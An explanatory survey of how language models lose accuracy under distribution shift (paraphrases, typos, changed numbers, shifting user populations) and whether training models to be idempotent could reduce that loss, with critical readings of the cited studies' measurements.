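# Robustness of language models to distribution shift, and whether consistency under repeated application improves it

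## What distribution shift and repeated application mean

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, the pretraining corpus, and usually tune it afterwards on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in that training or tuning data and the inputs the model receives in use. Language models often do worse under shift, and researchers have proposed many remedies. One is to require idempotence, which means that feeding the model's output back in as input produces the same output again.

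### From text to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06.

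A language model and the rule for picking its output together define a map f from text to text. If the rule uses sampling, f is random, and f(x) is one draw from the possible answers to the prompt x. Because the input and output are both text, any output can be used as a new input. An ordinary image classifier can't be applied to its own output this way, because it takes a photograph and returns a label such as "cat".

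### Inputs that change and answers that change

If x is an input and y is the right answer to it, the pair occurs with probability p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how common the input is and p(y|x) is how often y is the right answer to that input. A distribution shift can change either factor.

Statisticians call a shift in which only p(x) changes covariate shift. Careless spelling is a simple example, since it changes how words are written but not what they mean. To show the kinds of noise common on social media, Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, made up a line that has "actualy" for "actually", "hARD" for "hard" and "tbh" for "to be honest". A competent translator would produce much the same French for this line as for a cleaned-up version. In May 2018, Google Translate garbled the grammar and turned "tbh" into the meaningless "hb".

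A change in p(y|x), where the same words call for a different answer, is usually called concept shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Naming the product in the prompt largely removes the problem, because the two inputs are then different. Often p(x) and p(y|x) change at the same time.

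The distinction limits what idempotence could do. Feeding an output back uses only the input and the model. If the model receives "it doesn't run" with no hint of the product, it computes the same first and second outputs whether the writer was pleased or furious. Any benefit therefore has to come from cases where the inputs have changed but the right answers to them have not.

Terms for distribution shift vary between papers. "Label shift" means a change in p(y|x) in the 2022 review, while Michel uses it for a change in how common each answer is, with p(x|y) held fixed. A claim of robustness to "label shift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition its author used. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic shift" for a change in p(y|x), whether or not p(x) changes too, and includes the arrival of classes that the training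 data lacked.

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different source. The robustness gap is a model's performance on in-distribution data minus its performance on OOD data, on the same measure. The gap can shrink even when the model gets worse on both. For example, if a new training method lowers a model's score from 90 to 80 on in-distribution data and from 70 to 68 on OOD data, the gap falls from 20 points to 12.

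### The trouble with "out-of-distribution"

For a small model whose trainers kept the data, anyone can check whether a test set differs from it. For most large language models the label "OOD" is closer to a guess, because outsiders do not know what the pretraining corpus contains. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much developers disclose, has an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, with training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. (That edition also added indicators and companies, so part of the fall may come from a changed yardstick.)

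Searching the public web cannot replace searching the training corpus, which may include non-public text. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) found that OpenAI's newer model recognised non-public text markedly better than its older one, which is consistent with such text making up a growing share of the training data. Probing the model from outside also has limits. The standard probe assumes that a model assigns higher probability to text from its training data, but language is repetitive, and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) illustrates that texts from inside and outside the corpus can have overlapping patterns of token-by-token loss.

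Even when a model's training data is public, it is hard to tell whether a test item is new to the model. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", which are training items worded differently from a test item but similar enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. The CodeForces figure is a lower bound, because they searched all of the post-training data but only a 1% sample of the pretraining data. No single filter that developers use to keep test items out of training removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

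The duplicates also affect scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that semantic duplicates make up about 4 items in 10,000, then tuned models on data with that proportion. Accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, rose by 10 to 11 points even on items whose duplicates were not in the tuning data. In wider experiments, related benchmarks mostly did not improve. A supposedly shifted test set may therefore closely match the training data in everything but wording, which makes the measured robustness gap too small. The gap is too large if the contamination is in the in-distribution set instead.

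*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a 2022 review, classifies experiments whose shift nobody has verified as "assumed shift". Their share had been growing over the preceding years, mostly in studies that ran a pretrained model directly on a test set. The review attributes this growth to ever larger corpora that are often not public.

There are two ways around the problem, each with a drawback. One is to train a model from scratch on data that the experimenter controls. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a small model learns, character by character, from machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors. The test inputs then have one typo in each of a chosen percentage of words. This shift is about as clean as possible, but the experiment uses only a toy model. The other way is to define shift relative to the tuning data, which the experimenter has.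 This works for models of any size, but it only supports the claim that the test inputs differ from the tuning set, because the pretraining corpus may well have contained similar inputs.

### Applying a function twice

Sorting the list 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. Sorting the result gives 1, 2, 3 again. Sorting is idempotent, which means that f(f(x)) = f(x) for every input x.

Reversing, by contrast, turns the list 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3, and a second reversal brings back 3, 1, 2. Further reversals repeat this two-step cycle and never settle, because each output resembles the one two applications earlier and differs from the one just before it.

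A fixed point of a function f is an input y that f returns unchanged, so that f(y) = y. A function is idempotent exactly when all its outputs are fixed points. Reversing a list is not idempotent, because some lists, such as 1, 2, 1, are fixed points, but most are not.

Idempotence does not guarantee correctness. A routine that sorts in descending order is idempotent, but it is wrong nearly every time if the task is to sort in ascending order. *Idempotent Generative Network* (Shocher, Dravid and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler example, the identity function, which is idempotent because it returns whatever it receives. A wrong output is a stable error if the model returns it unchanged when applied to it again, and an idempotent model can make many such errors.

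Real models are rarely exactly idempotent. A model's idempotence error is the distance between its first output, f(x), and the output it gives when f(x) is fed back in, f(f(x)). The distance is obvious for numbers, but for text someone has to choose a measure, and exact match, word overlap and similarity of meaning can give very different results for the same pair of outputs.

Sampling can make a model's answers differ between applications even when its output probabilities stay the same. If a model ignores its input and answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3, a second application leaves those probabilities unchanged, but the two answers differ by chance in 42% of trials (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Anyone who reports an idempotence error for a sampled model needs to know how much of it is sampling noise.

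How to apply a model repeatedly also depends on whether its output can serve as the next input on its own. A model that corrects spelling can take its own corrected paragraph as input. But if a model answers "Paris" to a question about France, the next input has to include the question too, because "Paris" alone gives the model little to work with.

### Four things called consistency

An idempotence constraint is a loss (a number that training reduces) designed to lower the idempotence error. Developers can apply it during training or at test time. Because "consistency" already has at least three other meanings in work on language models, the natural name "self-consistency constraint" could be confusing.

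The best-known method is majority voting. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many written-out solutions to the same question from a model and kept the most frequent final answer. The idea is that sound reasoning leads to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. With 40 attempts per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Voting also helped slightly under distribution shift. When the worked examples in the prompt joined the last letters of two words and the test questions used four words, PaLM's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 70.8%, though the two smallest models gained nothing. But voting never feeds an answer back into the model or changes its weights, so these results are not evidence about idempotence. Someone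 who says that "self-consistency" improves robustness quite likely means this method.

A model is prompt-invariant if it behaves the same way on different prompts that ask for the same thing. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, include this in their definition of robustness, which requires accurate responses however a user phrases the question. Their formula has separate terms for the loss on the original prompt, the loss on the altered prompt and the distance between the two results, with adjustable weights on the last two. Separate terms are sensible because a model can give the same wrong answer to every phrasing. Researchers have developed methods to train for prompt invariance directly. Prompt invariance concerns a model's outputs on two versions of a prompt, whereas idempotence concerns whether the output stays the same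 when it is fed back into the model.

Consistency can also mean that a model's answers to logically related questions could all be true together. For example, a model that answers "yes" to "Is Everest higher than K2?" should answer "no" to "Is K2 higher than Everest?".

A model that answers "yes" to everything shows how the four kinds of consistency differ. Its votes are unanimous, it is invariant to rewording, and it is idempotent, since it returns "yes" when given "yes". It is inconsistent only on the pair of questions about mountains. A model can therefore have three of the four kinds without knowing anything, so a rise in any of them is worth reporting only alongside a measure of accuracy.

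### The hypothesis and its three links

The hypothesis is that if a language model is trained or adapted so that applying it a second time does not change its output, it will answer correctly more often on inputs that differ from its training or tuning data.

The idea came from Shocher and colleagues, who in 2023 trained an image generator to be idempotent so that it would turn noise and damaged pictures into realistic ones. In *IT³*, Durasov, Shocher and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to image classifiers and regression networks. They lowered the idempotence error with test-time training, which updates the weights on the unlabelled test input before the model answers, and reported better predictions under distribution shift.

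For language models the hypothesis needs three links to hold:

1. Shifted inputs raise the idempotence error.
2. Training or test-time updates can lower the error on those inputs.
3. Lowering it makes the answers more often right.

Each can fail while the others hold. If a model makes stable errors on unfamiliar inputs, its idempotence error stays low where it is most often wrong, so the constraint does little to correct those errors. If training lowers idempotence error only on text like the training text, the benefit doesn't extend to shifted inputs.

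The hardest of the three questions is whether lower idempotence error means better answers, and a correlation is not enough to settle it. If idempotence error turned out to be high wherever a model makes mistakes, it would be a useful warning sign, but reducing it would not necessarily remove the mistakes. Shocher and colleagues explain that training can reduce the error in their image generator in two ways. It can change the first output to one that the model already leaves unchanged, or it can change the model so that it leaves a bad output unchanged. The second way lowers the measured error without correcting the mistake, which becomes a fixed point of the model.

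## Measuring the loss when a question is reworded or reformatted

The mildest distribution shift changes only the surface of a question, such as its wording, spelling or layout, and keeps the task and the right answer the same. An idempotence constraint should be most likely to help here. To test whether it reduces the loss, researchers first need to measure the loss accurately. The loss ranges from zero to 27 points in the studies below, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers measured it.

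### The procedure

The tester takes questions with known answers, writes one or more variants of each, and checks that every variant has the intended answer. The model then answers the originals and the variants under identical settings. The originals and variants must cover the same questions, since otherwise a difference in difficulty between the two sets counts as a loss.

If A₀ is the accuracy on the original questions and A₁ to Aₖ are the accuracies on k sets of variants, the mean loss is A₀ minus the average of A₁ to Aₖ, which is the robustness gap for this shift. The worst-variant loss is A₀ minus the lowest of A₁ to Aₖ, which is the loss for a user who happens to use the worst phrasing. The flip rate is the share of questions for which the model's answer differs between versions.

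The mean loss can be small even when many answers change. Suppose that rewording 100 questions turns 10 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. The mean loss is only 2 percentage points, but 18 questions went from right to wrong or the reverse. The flip rate is higher still if some wrong answers turned into other wrong answers.

The flips also determine how precisely the loss is estimated. If b questions out of n go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the standard error of the loss is about √(b + c)/n. In the example this is 4.2 points, so a loss of 2 points cannot be distinguished from zero. With 10,000 questions and the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, and a 2-point loss is almost certainly real.

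### Paraphrased benchmark questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each question. The answer options and their order stayed the same, and the researchers always took a model's most probable answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

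On average, a model answered 70% to 85% of the questions the same way in all six versions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower on random mixtures of the versions than on the original wording. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did, while 5 scored about the same and 1 scored higher. The models' rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, and a tau of 0.9 means that about 95% of pairs of models keep their order.

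The size of the models' loss is less clear. Lunardi and colleagues give an average accuracy of 0.54 on both the first paraphrase and the last. The models' original scores average about 0.585 if each benchmark counts equally, but about 0.55 if each question does, because the three largest benchmarks are also the hardest. The average loss is therefore around 4.5 points if the 0.54 weights benchmarks equally, and 1 point or less if it weights questions equally. The count of 28 models doesn't show how large the loss was, because with thousands of questions even a tiny loss falls outside the range of the mixtures.

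The main weakness is that the paraphrases may not preserve the answer. The researchers leave manual checks to later work and rely on indirect evidence, such as the growing number of different answers as they add paraphrases. But adding a paraphrase can never lower that number, whether or not it is faithful. The researchers also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally, which could change the meaning. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the model must choose which of four endings best continues an unfinished passage, and completing the passage may change which ending fits. Some of the flips may well be correct answers to questions whose meaning had changed.

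The study also found that among models with more than 15 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the more consistent ones were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51. This may be because the weakest models choose the same option number every time, which would make them consistent but inaccurate. The six weakest models have almost identical accuracies on every benchmark, averaging 24%, which is about what a model would get by answering that way.

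### Typos, templates and a planted hint

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, before and after changing prompts in ten ways.

| Task | Change | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Different currency sign | 96 | 91 |
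| Same | Typos and abbreviations | 96 | 80 |
| Find the name that occurs only once | Chinese names | 98 | 83 |
| Same | Rephrased template | 98 | 71 |
| Name a city's country | Template in another language | 90 | 86 |
| Same | Different worked examples | 90 | 78 |
| MMLU | "Alfa, Bravo" for "A, B" | 65 | 60 |
| Same | Distracting fifth option | 65 | 55 |
| Refuse questions about Harry Potter | Longer passage | 97 | 96 |
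| Same | Rephrased template | 97 | 92 |

These losses are not typical, because the researchers wanted to predict when a model would go wrong and so picked changes that caused a notable drop.

Two of the larger drops also come from changes to more than the wording or format. The original name task asks for the name that isn't repeated in a sentence. The rephrased version tells a short story and asks which character probably receives an object. The right name is the same, but finding it takes a different kind of reasoning. On MMLU, the fifth option is a false hint that reads "The correct answer is A". To avoid having two right answers, Huang and colleagues removed every question whose answer really was A. The baseline is 65% in both MMLU rows, so they apparently kept those questions in the baseline. If the model tends to choose option A, part of the 10-point loss comes from removing those questions.

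The city task shows why the worst variant matters. A further test changed only the country the two worked examples came from. Accuracy fell by 1 point with examples from Vietnam and by 18 points with examples from Suriname, so someone who tried only one variant could have reported either loss.

Rephrasing the template also made the model's confidence less useful for detecting mistakes. On the name task, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 94% of the time with the original template, but only 65% with the rephrased one. Idempotence error would have to pass the same test before it could be relied on to detect mistakes on unfamiliar phrasing.

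### The same calculation with other numbers

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) changes the numbers in arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the altered version, she sells 30 and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36. The calculation keeps its form but the correct answer changes, so the test compares whether the model is right on each version, not whether its two answers match.

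To make the variants, GPT-OSS (120B) wrote each problem's calculation as a formula, and a program kept only the formulas that reproduced the known answer. The model then proposed new numbers and listed the phrases to edit. The program made the edits and computed the new answer. After further automatic checks, 732 GSM8K problems remained, or 39% of the source problems. For two simpler sets, MAWPS and MultiArith, at least 94% remained.

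On the altered GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS got 87.8% right, DeepSeek-R1 (70B) 80.6% and Gemma4 (31B) 74.2%. On the two simpler sets, all three models scored above 96%.

Barker and colleagues report GSM8K drops of 12 points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma4, all measured from a baseline of 100%. That baseline is correct only for GPT-OSS, because they built the set from problems that GPT-OSS had solved. Gemma4 had solved 1,627 of the original 2,000 problems, so it had solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. The corresponding maximum for DeepSeek-R1 is 88%. If the 732 problems kept in the final set are typical of the 1,885, the true losses are at most about 12 points for Gemma4 and 7 for DeepSeek-R1. Scoring both models on the original versions of those 732 problems would have given the exact losses.

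The pipeline also rejected the most problems from GSM8K, so more faulty ones probably passed its checks there than in the simpler sets. A manual inspection would best start with the altered problems that all three models got wrong.

### Originals that the model has memorised

A model that has memorised a benchmark question and its answer does well on the original wording whether or not it understands the question, and rewording can remove this advantage. The measured loss then reflects both memorisation and sensitivity to wording.

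A comparison in *At the Edge of Understanding* suggests how large this effect can be. The researchers added typos to MMLU questions by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing capitals. They left numerals alone because a reader can't recover a changed number. Typos can also change a word's meaning, as when a swap turns "causal" into "casual". With typos in 75% of words, GPT-4o mini's score fell by about 13 points on MMLU, whose questions circulate widely, from 82.1% to 68.8%. It fell by about 6 points, from 65.3% to 59.5%, on MMLU-CF, a version of the benchmark designed to be free of contamination. The two sets contain different questions, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

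The way the loss grew is also consistent with memorisation. More than half of the 13-point loss occurred with typos in only 5% of the words, and a single typo is enough to break a word-for-word match.

Lunardi and colleagues looked for the same effect by comparing benchmarks of different ages, assuming that older questions are more likely to be in the training data. More models lost accuracy on the older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the correlation of −0.33 was not significant. Memorisation can also make the measured loss too small if a paraphrase resembles one of the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in training data.

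### Noise that looks like sensitivity

Sampling noise inflates the flip rate just as it inflates the idempotence error, and the inflation grows with the number of versions. The model that answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" otherwise gives the same answer six times in a row only 12% of the time. A test with an original and five paraphrases would therefore classify it as unstable on 88% of questions because of noise alone. Evaluators can correct for this by also repeating the original wording and comparing the flips between wordings with the flips between repeats.

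The worst-variant loss is especially sensitive to sampling noise. If ten variants are equally hard and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest score will on average be about 3 points below the mean by chance.

Selecting questions that the model solved on a first run also creates an apparent loss. If a model's answers are sampled and it has a 90% chance of solving each question, it will miss 10% of the selected questions on a second run, even if they are unchanged. This may explain part of GPT-OSS's 12-point drop. But GPT-OSS solved all 570 altered MultiArith problems, so the effect must be small on easy questions.

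*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) handles noise more carefully, though it measures choices rather than accuracy. Its prompts ask a model what to protect first, such as a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. The researchers sampled four answers to each paraphrase, matched 262 prompts with their originals, and computed confidence intervals that account for similarity between related prompts. They found no reliable shift in any of four models, but noted that other rewordings could still have an effect.

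### Whether stronger models lose less

Older models could be extremely sensitive to the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose accuracy on the worst was 9%. It also cites a test of 20 models in which paraphrases did change the rankings. One possible reason for the difference from Lunardi's result is that rewording an instruction shared by all the questions can move every score in the same direction, whereas the effects of thousands of separate rewordings tend to average out.

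Stronger models have since lost fewer points, but their errors have not always risen by a smaller proportion. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, typos in 5% of the words of MMLU questions lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 15.7 points, GPT-4o mini by 7.3, and GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, by 4.8. But the number of wrong answers rose by 47%, 40% and 55% respectively, so GPT-5-thinking-nano, the strongest of the three, was no more robust in proportion to its errors. Most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos.

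The kind of change made to a prompt seems to affect the loss at least as much as the choice of model. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of sensitivity to prompt changes, the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell roughly fifteen times as much under word-level changes as under paraphrase (6.49 against about 0.4). Its losses under word-level changes were comparable to those of open-weight models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, argues that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples but are still sensitive to phrasing, output format and the available tools.

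None of these accuracy measurements covers the flagship models of autumn 2026. Typos are probably better than paraphrases for testing idempotence on a strong model, because paraphrases may lower its accuracy so little that there is almost nothing to recover.

### Extra features inside the model

*At the Edge of Understanding* offers one explanation of why typos hurt performance, using a sparse autoencoder to examine the language model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

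The researchers counted how many features became active as they added typos. In their toy model, trained on children's stories, the count rose almost linearly and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. In Llama 3.1 8B, on MMLU-CF, it rose by up to 10% while accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%. They interpret this to mean that unfamiliar text activates irrelevant concepts, which then interfere with the model's answers.

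The counts alone can't establish this, because a misspelt word often splits into more tokens, which gives more features a chance to become active. This explanation doesn't apply to the toy model, since it reads single characters and the typos don't change the length of the text, but it could account for some of the rise in Llama.

Better evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers trained Llama so that its features on faulty speech transcripts moved towards its features on the clean text. After training, it answered 58.3% of questions about the faulty transcripts exactly right, up from 49.5%, as the account predicts. But it also improved on clean text, from 60.0% to 67.9%, even though clean text has no transcription errors to cause spurious features. The gap between clean and faulty text only shrank from 10.5 points to 9.6, so most of the gain probably came from something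 other than removing the effects of the noise.

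## Measuring the loss when users, periods and subjects change

Once a model is in use, the questions it receives change as new people start using it, existing users find new jobs for it, and new subjects come up. The resulting losses in performance are harder to measure than those from typos and paraphrases, which don't change what is being asked. A tester can compare a question containing a typo with its original, but a request that a new user sends in December has no original. If a model does worse on December's prompts than on June's, December's prompts may be harder. The tester also has to show that the two sets of prompts differ, and by how much, rather than assume a shift.

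### How far apart two sets of texts are

One score for this purpose is MAUVE. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, describe it as a way to compare machine-written text with human writing, but it works on any two sets of texts. The calculation has five steps:

1. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
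2. A clustering algorithm pools the embeddings from both sets and sorts them into groups of near neighbours.
3. For each set, the program works out what share of the texts falls into each group. (It first adds a small constant, usually 1/2, to every count, so that no share is zero.) This gives two lists of frequencies, P and Q.
4. The program mixes the two lists in many proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q with λ between 0 and 1. For each mixture it computes how far P and Q are from R, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For P this is the sum of Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Rᵢ) over the groups, which is zero if P and R are identical.
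5. It converts each divergence d into exp(−c·d), where c is a positive constant. Every mixture then gives one point in a square with sides of length 1, and MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points.

A score of 1 means the two sets fill the groups in the same proportions, and a score near 0 means they share almost no groups. Suppose there are only two groups, coding questions and story requests. If one set is 80% coding and the other is 80% stories, MAUVE is about 0.36 with c = 5.

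The score depends heavily on c. Ignoring the small constant in step 3, two sets with no groups in common would score 0.004 with c = 5 but 0.5 with c = 1, so a score of 0.54 means little by itself. Pillutla and colleagues advise using MAUVE only to compare scores computed in the same way, and repeating each calculation because the clustering starts from a random point. They also recommend at least 1,000 texts per set, because smaller samples make the sets look too similar, and at least 256 tokens per text, because the score can miss differences between shorter texts.

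Another measure of how much the two sets differ is how well a classifier can learn to tell them apart, although it can't show any further difference once the classifier separates them perfectly. Perplexity measures how improbable the new texts are according to a model tuned on the old ones. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that the sets share. Tamang and colleagues point out that nobody has yet established a best practice for detecting shift in complex real-world data.

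All these measures depend only on the distribution of inputs, p(x). If people ask the same questions next year but the right answers have changed, none of the measures will show a shift.

### How LENS compares models

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used a method they call LENS to measure the size of the shift in real prompts and the resulting loss. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering the public free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for the transcripts. Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 opening messages in English, each with the chatbot's reply.

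They divided the prompts by time, user and place. For time, they sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 equal buckets, which they call months. For users, they treated each IP address as a person and formed eight groups based on when the address first appeared and how many prompts it sent per day. For place, they used nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. Pairing tuning data from one bucket with test prompts from another gave 64 settings over time, 56 between user groups and 72 between places, for a total of 192.

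Each setting compares two models with the same base. The mismatched model learns from prompts and replies that come from a different user group or place than the test prompts, or from data that ends in an earlier month. The oracle model learns from the same amount of data, drawn from the setting that supplies the test prompts. Both learn to imitate the replies of OpenAI's models, from 10,000 examples each (5,000 for places). Training three bases (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B) on each of 27 mismatched tuning sets gave 81 mismatched models. For each of 100 test prompts per setting and base, GPT-4o picked the better of the two answers or declared a tie.

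That gives 57,600 comparisons. The paper's figure of 4.68 million training prompts is less informative because it counts the same data again for every setting and base.

### What a loss rate measures

The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the mismatched model loses to the oracle, not a fall in accuracy. If the oracle's answers were always slightly better, the loss rate would be 100%, even if both models answered every question correctly. If the two models were equally good and never tied, it would be 50%.

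In one example, Seegmiller and Preum tuned a Qwen2.5-7B model on months 0 to 3 and compared it on month 7 with an oracle tuned on months 0 to 7. Out of 100 comparisons, the older model lost 53, won 30 and tied 15. The other two are unexplained, and may be cases where the judge gave no usable verdict. If the models were equally good, each would have lost about 41 of the 83 decided comparisons, so the older data led to roughly 12 extra losses. The net loss is 23 points, with a standard error of √(53 + 30)/100, or about 9 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 5 and 41.

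The loss rate isn't a robustness gap either. It shows only how much better the oracle's tuning data would have been. It can't show how much worse the model became when its users changed, because LENS never scores the mismatched model on prompts like those it learned from. Testing both models on the same prompts does, however, prevent a harder month from being mistaken for a shift.

### Small losses over time, enormous ones elsewhere

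The results below are averages over the three base models.

| What changes | MAUVE | Lost (%) | Won (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| User group | 0.61 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Place | 0.05 | 88 | 1 | 9 |
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The prompts clearly shift, since random samples from the whole collection score 0.96, far above the other three rows. BLEU gives the same ranking as MAUVE, with places furthest apart and user groups closest. Perplexity separates the sets much less well. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that this is because the base models were trained on so much text that few prompts have high perplexity.

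The loss rates are harder to interpret. Their average is 73%, which is the headline result, but no axis is anywhere near that figure. Over time the mismatched model does almost as well as the oracle, losing 44% and winning 37%. Between user groups and places it hardly ever wins. (Seegmiller and Preum give the user-group figure as both 87% and 88%.)

MAUVE doesn't explain the difference. User groups are closer together than periods, yet the loss rate between them is twice as high. California and Tokyo have a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average between periods, but their loss rate is 77%. A MAUVE score from one kind of shift therefore can't be used to predict the loss from another. Within each axis, though, Seegmiller and Preum find that loss rates tend to rise as the sets move further apart. Over time, distance and loss rate both increase with the lag between the tuning data and the test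 prompts.

Part of the contrast comes from the oracles' training data. In a user-group or place setting, all of the oracle's data comes from the test bucket. In the month-7 example, only an eighth of it comes from month 7, and half comes from months 0 to 3, the same months used to train the mismatched model, so the two models differ much less to begin with.

### Different teachers in different months

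The models in LENS learn from replies as well as prompts, and the replies don't all come from the same model. GPT-4 generated about 24% of the replies in WildChat, and GPT-3.5 generated the rest. The mix changed over time. Zhao and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 because of its cost, but from January 2024 more conversations used GPT-4 than GPT-3.5.

An oracle for one of the last months therefore learns from more GPT-4 replies than a model tuned only on earlier months. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-bench, a test of conversation, while GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, so the oracle could do better just because it had a better teacher, even if the prompts had not changed. For months during the suspension, the bias may be reversed. Seegmiller and Preum report no control for this, and the net loss over time is only about 7 points, so the difference in teachers could account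 for much of it. Having one model write all the replies would remove this bias.

The teachers probably also differ between user groups, because late adopters arrived when GPT-4 was more common, but this can't explain an 87% loss rate. If group A had a better teacher than group B, the model tuned on A should beat B's model on both groups' prompts. Since every pair of groups appears in both directions, wins and losses would then roughly balance across the 56 settings. Instead, the oracle won 98% of the decided comparisons.

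Such a lopsided result is hard to believe, because the models share a base, learn from thousands of ordinary chatbot replies and differ only in whose prompts they saw. Near-copies of the test prompts may have helped the oracle. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact repeats, but they also found that heavy users often send the same template with small changes, and one person's prompts could appear in both the oracle's tuning data and the test. Any advantage from this would be closer to memorisation than to robustness, but it should be small for groups of light users, whose prompts were more varied.

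The judge is another possible cause, since a language model may favour whichever answer comes first. Seegmiller and Preum instructed GPT-4o to ignore the order, but they don't report swapping the answers to check whether it did. But a fixed order would probably have made the results over time lopsided too, and they were not.

It would help to settle this if someone compared two models tuned on separate random samples from the same user group, which should split their comparisons evenly. LENS includes an equivalent control for MAUVE, in which random samples scored 0.96, but not for the loss rate. Until someone runs the loss-rate control, the 73% average is weak evidence of how much language models lose when their users change.

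### What changed in the prompts

Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts to find out what explained the scores. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. A typical early prompt asks for sentences using the word "impartial", while one from month 9 gives detailed rules for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. These pairs exaggerate the change, because the researchers drew the early prompts from the most typical tenth of the early set and the later ones from the tenth least like that set.

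*WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring chat logs, found that requests for Midjourney prompts form a distinct cluster in WildChat. If a template like the Midjourney one spreads, one group in step 2 of the MAUVE calculation grows and the score falls, even if everyone else's requests stay the same.

A few prolific people may account for some of the differences between places. Both of the Massachusetts prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print are requests for a "vividly detailed" story, and both from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about American college sport. One Paris prompt is in French, although the data should contain only English. Comparing places therefore mixes geography with language and personal habits, and a MAUVE of 0.05 doesn't mean that people in Paris and Pennsylvania generally want different things.

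The user groups have a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues found that some people's IP addresses changed even during a conversation, so a "late adopter" may be an early user with a new address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, also uses IP addresses to link conversations in a later release of WildChat, and interprets its user-level results cautiously for this reason.

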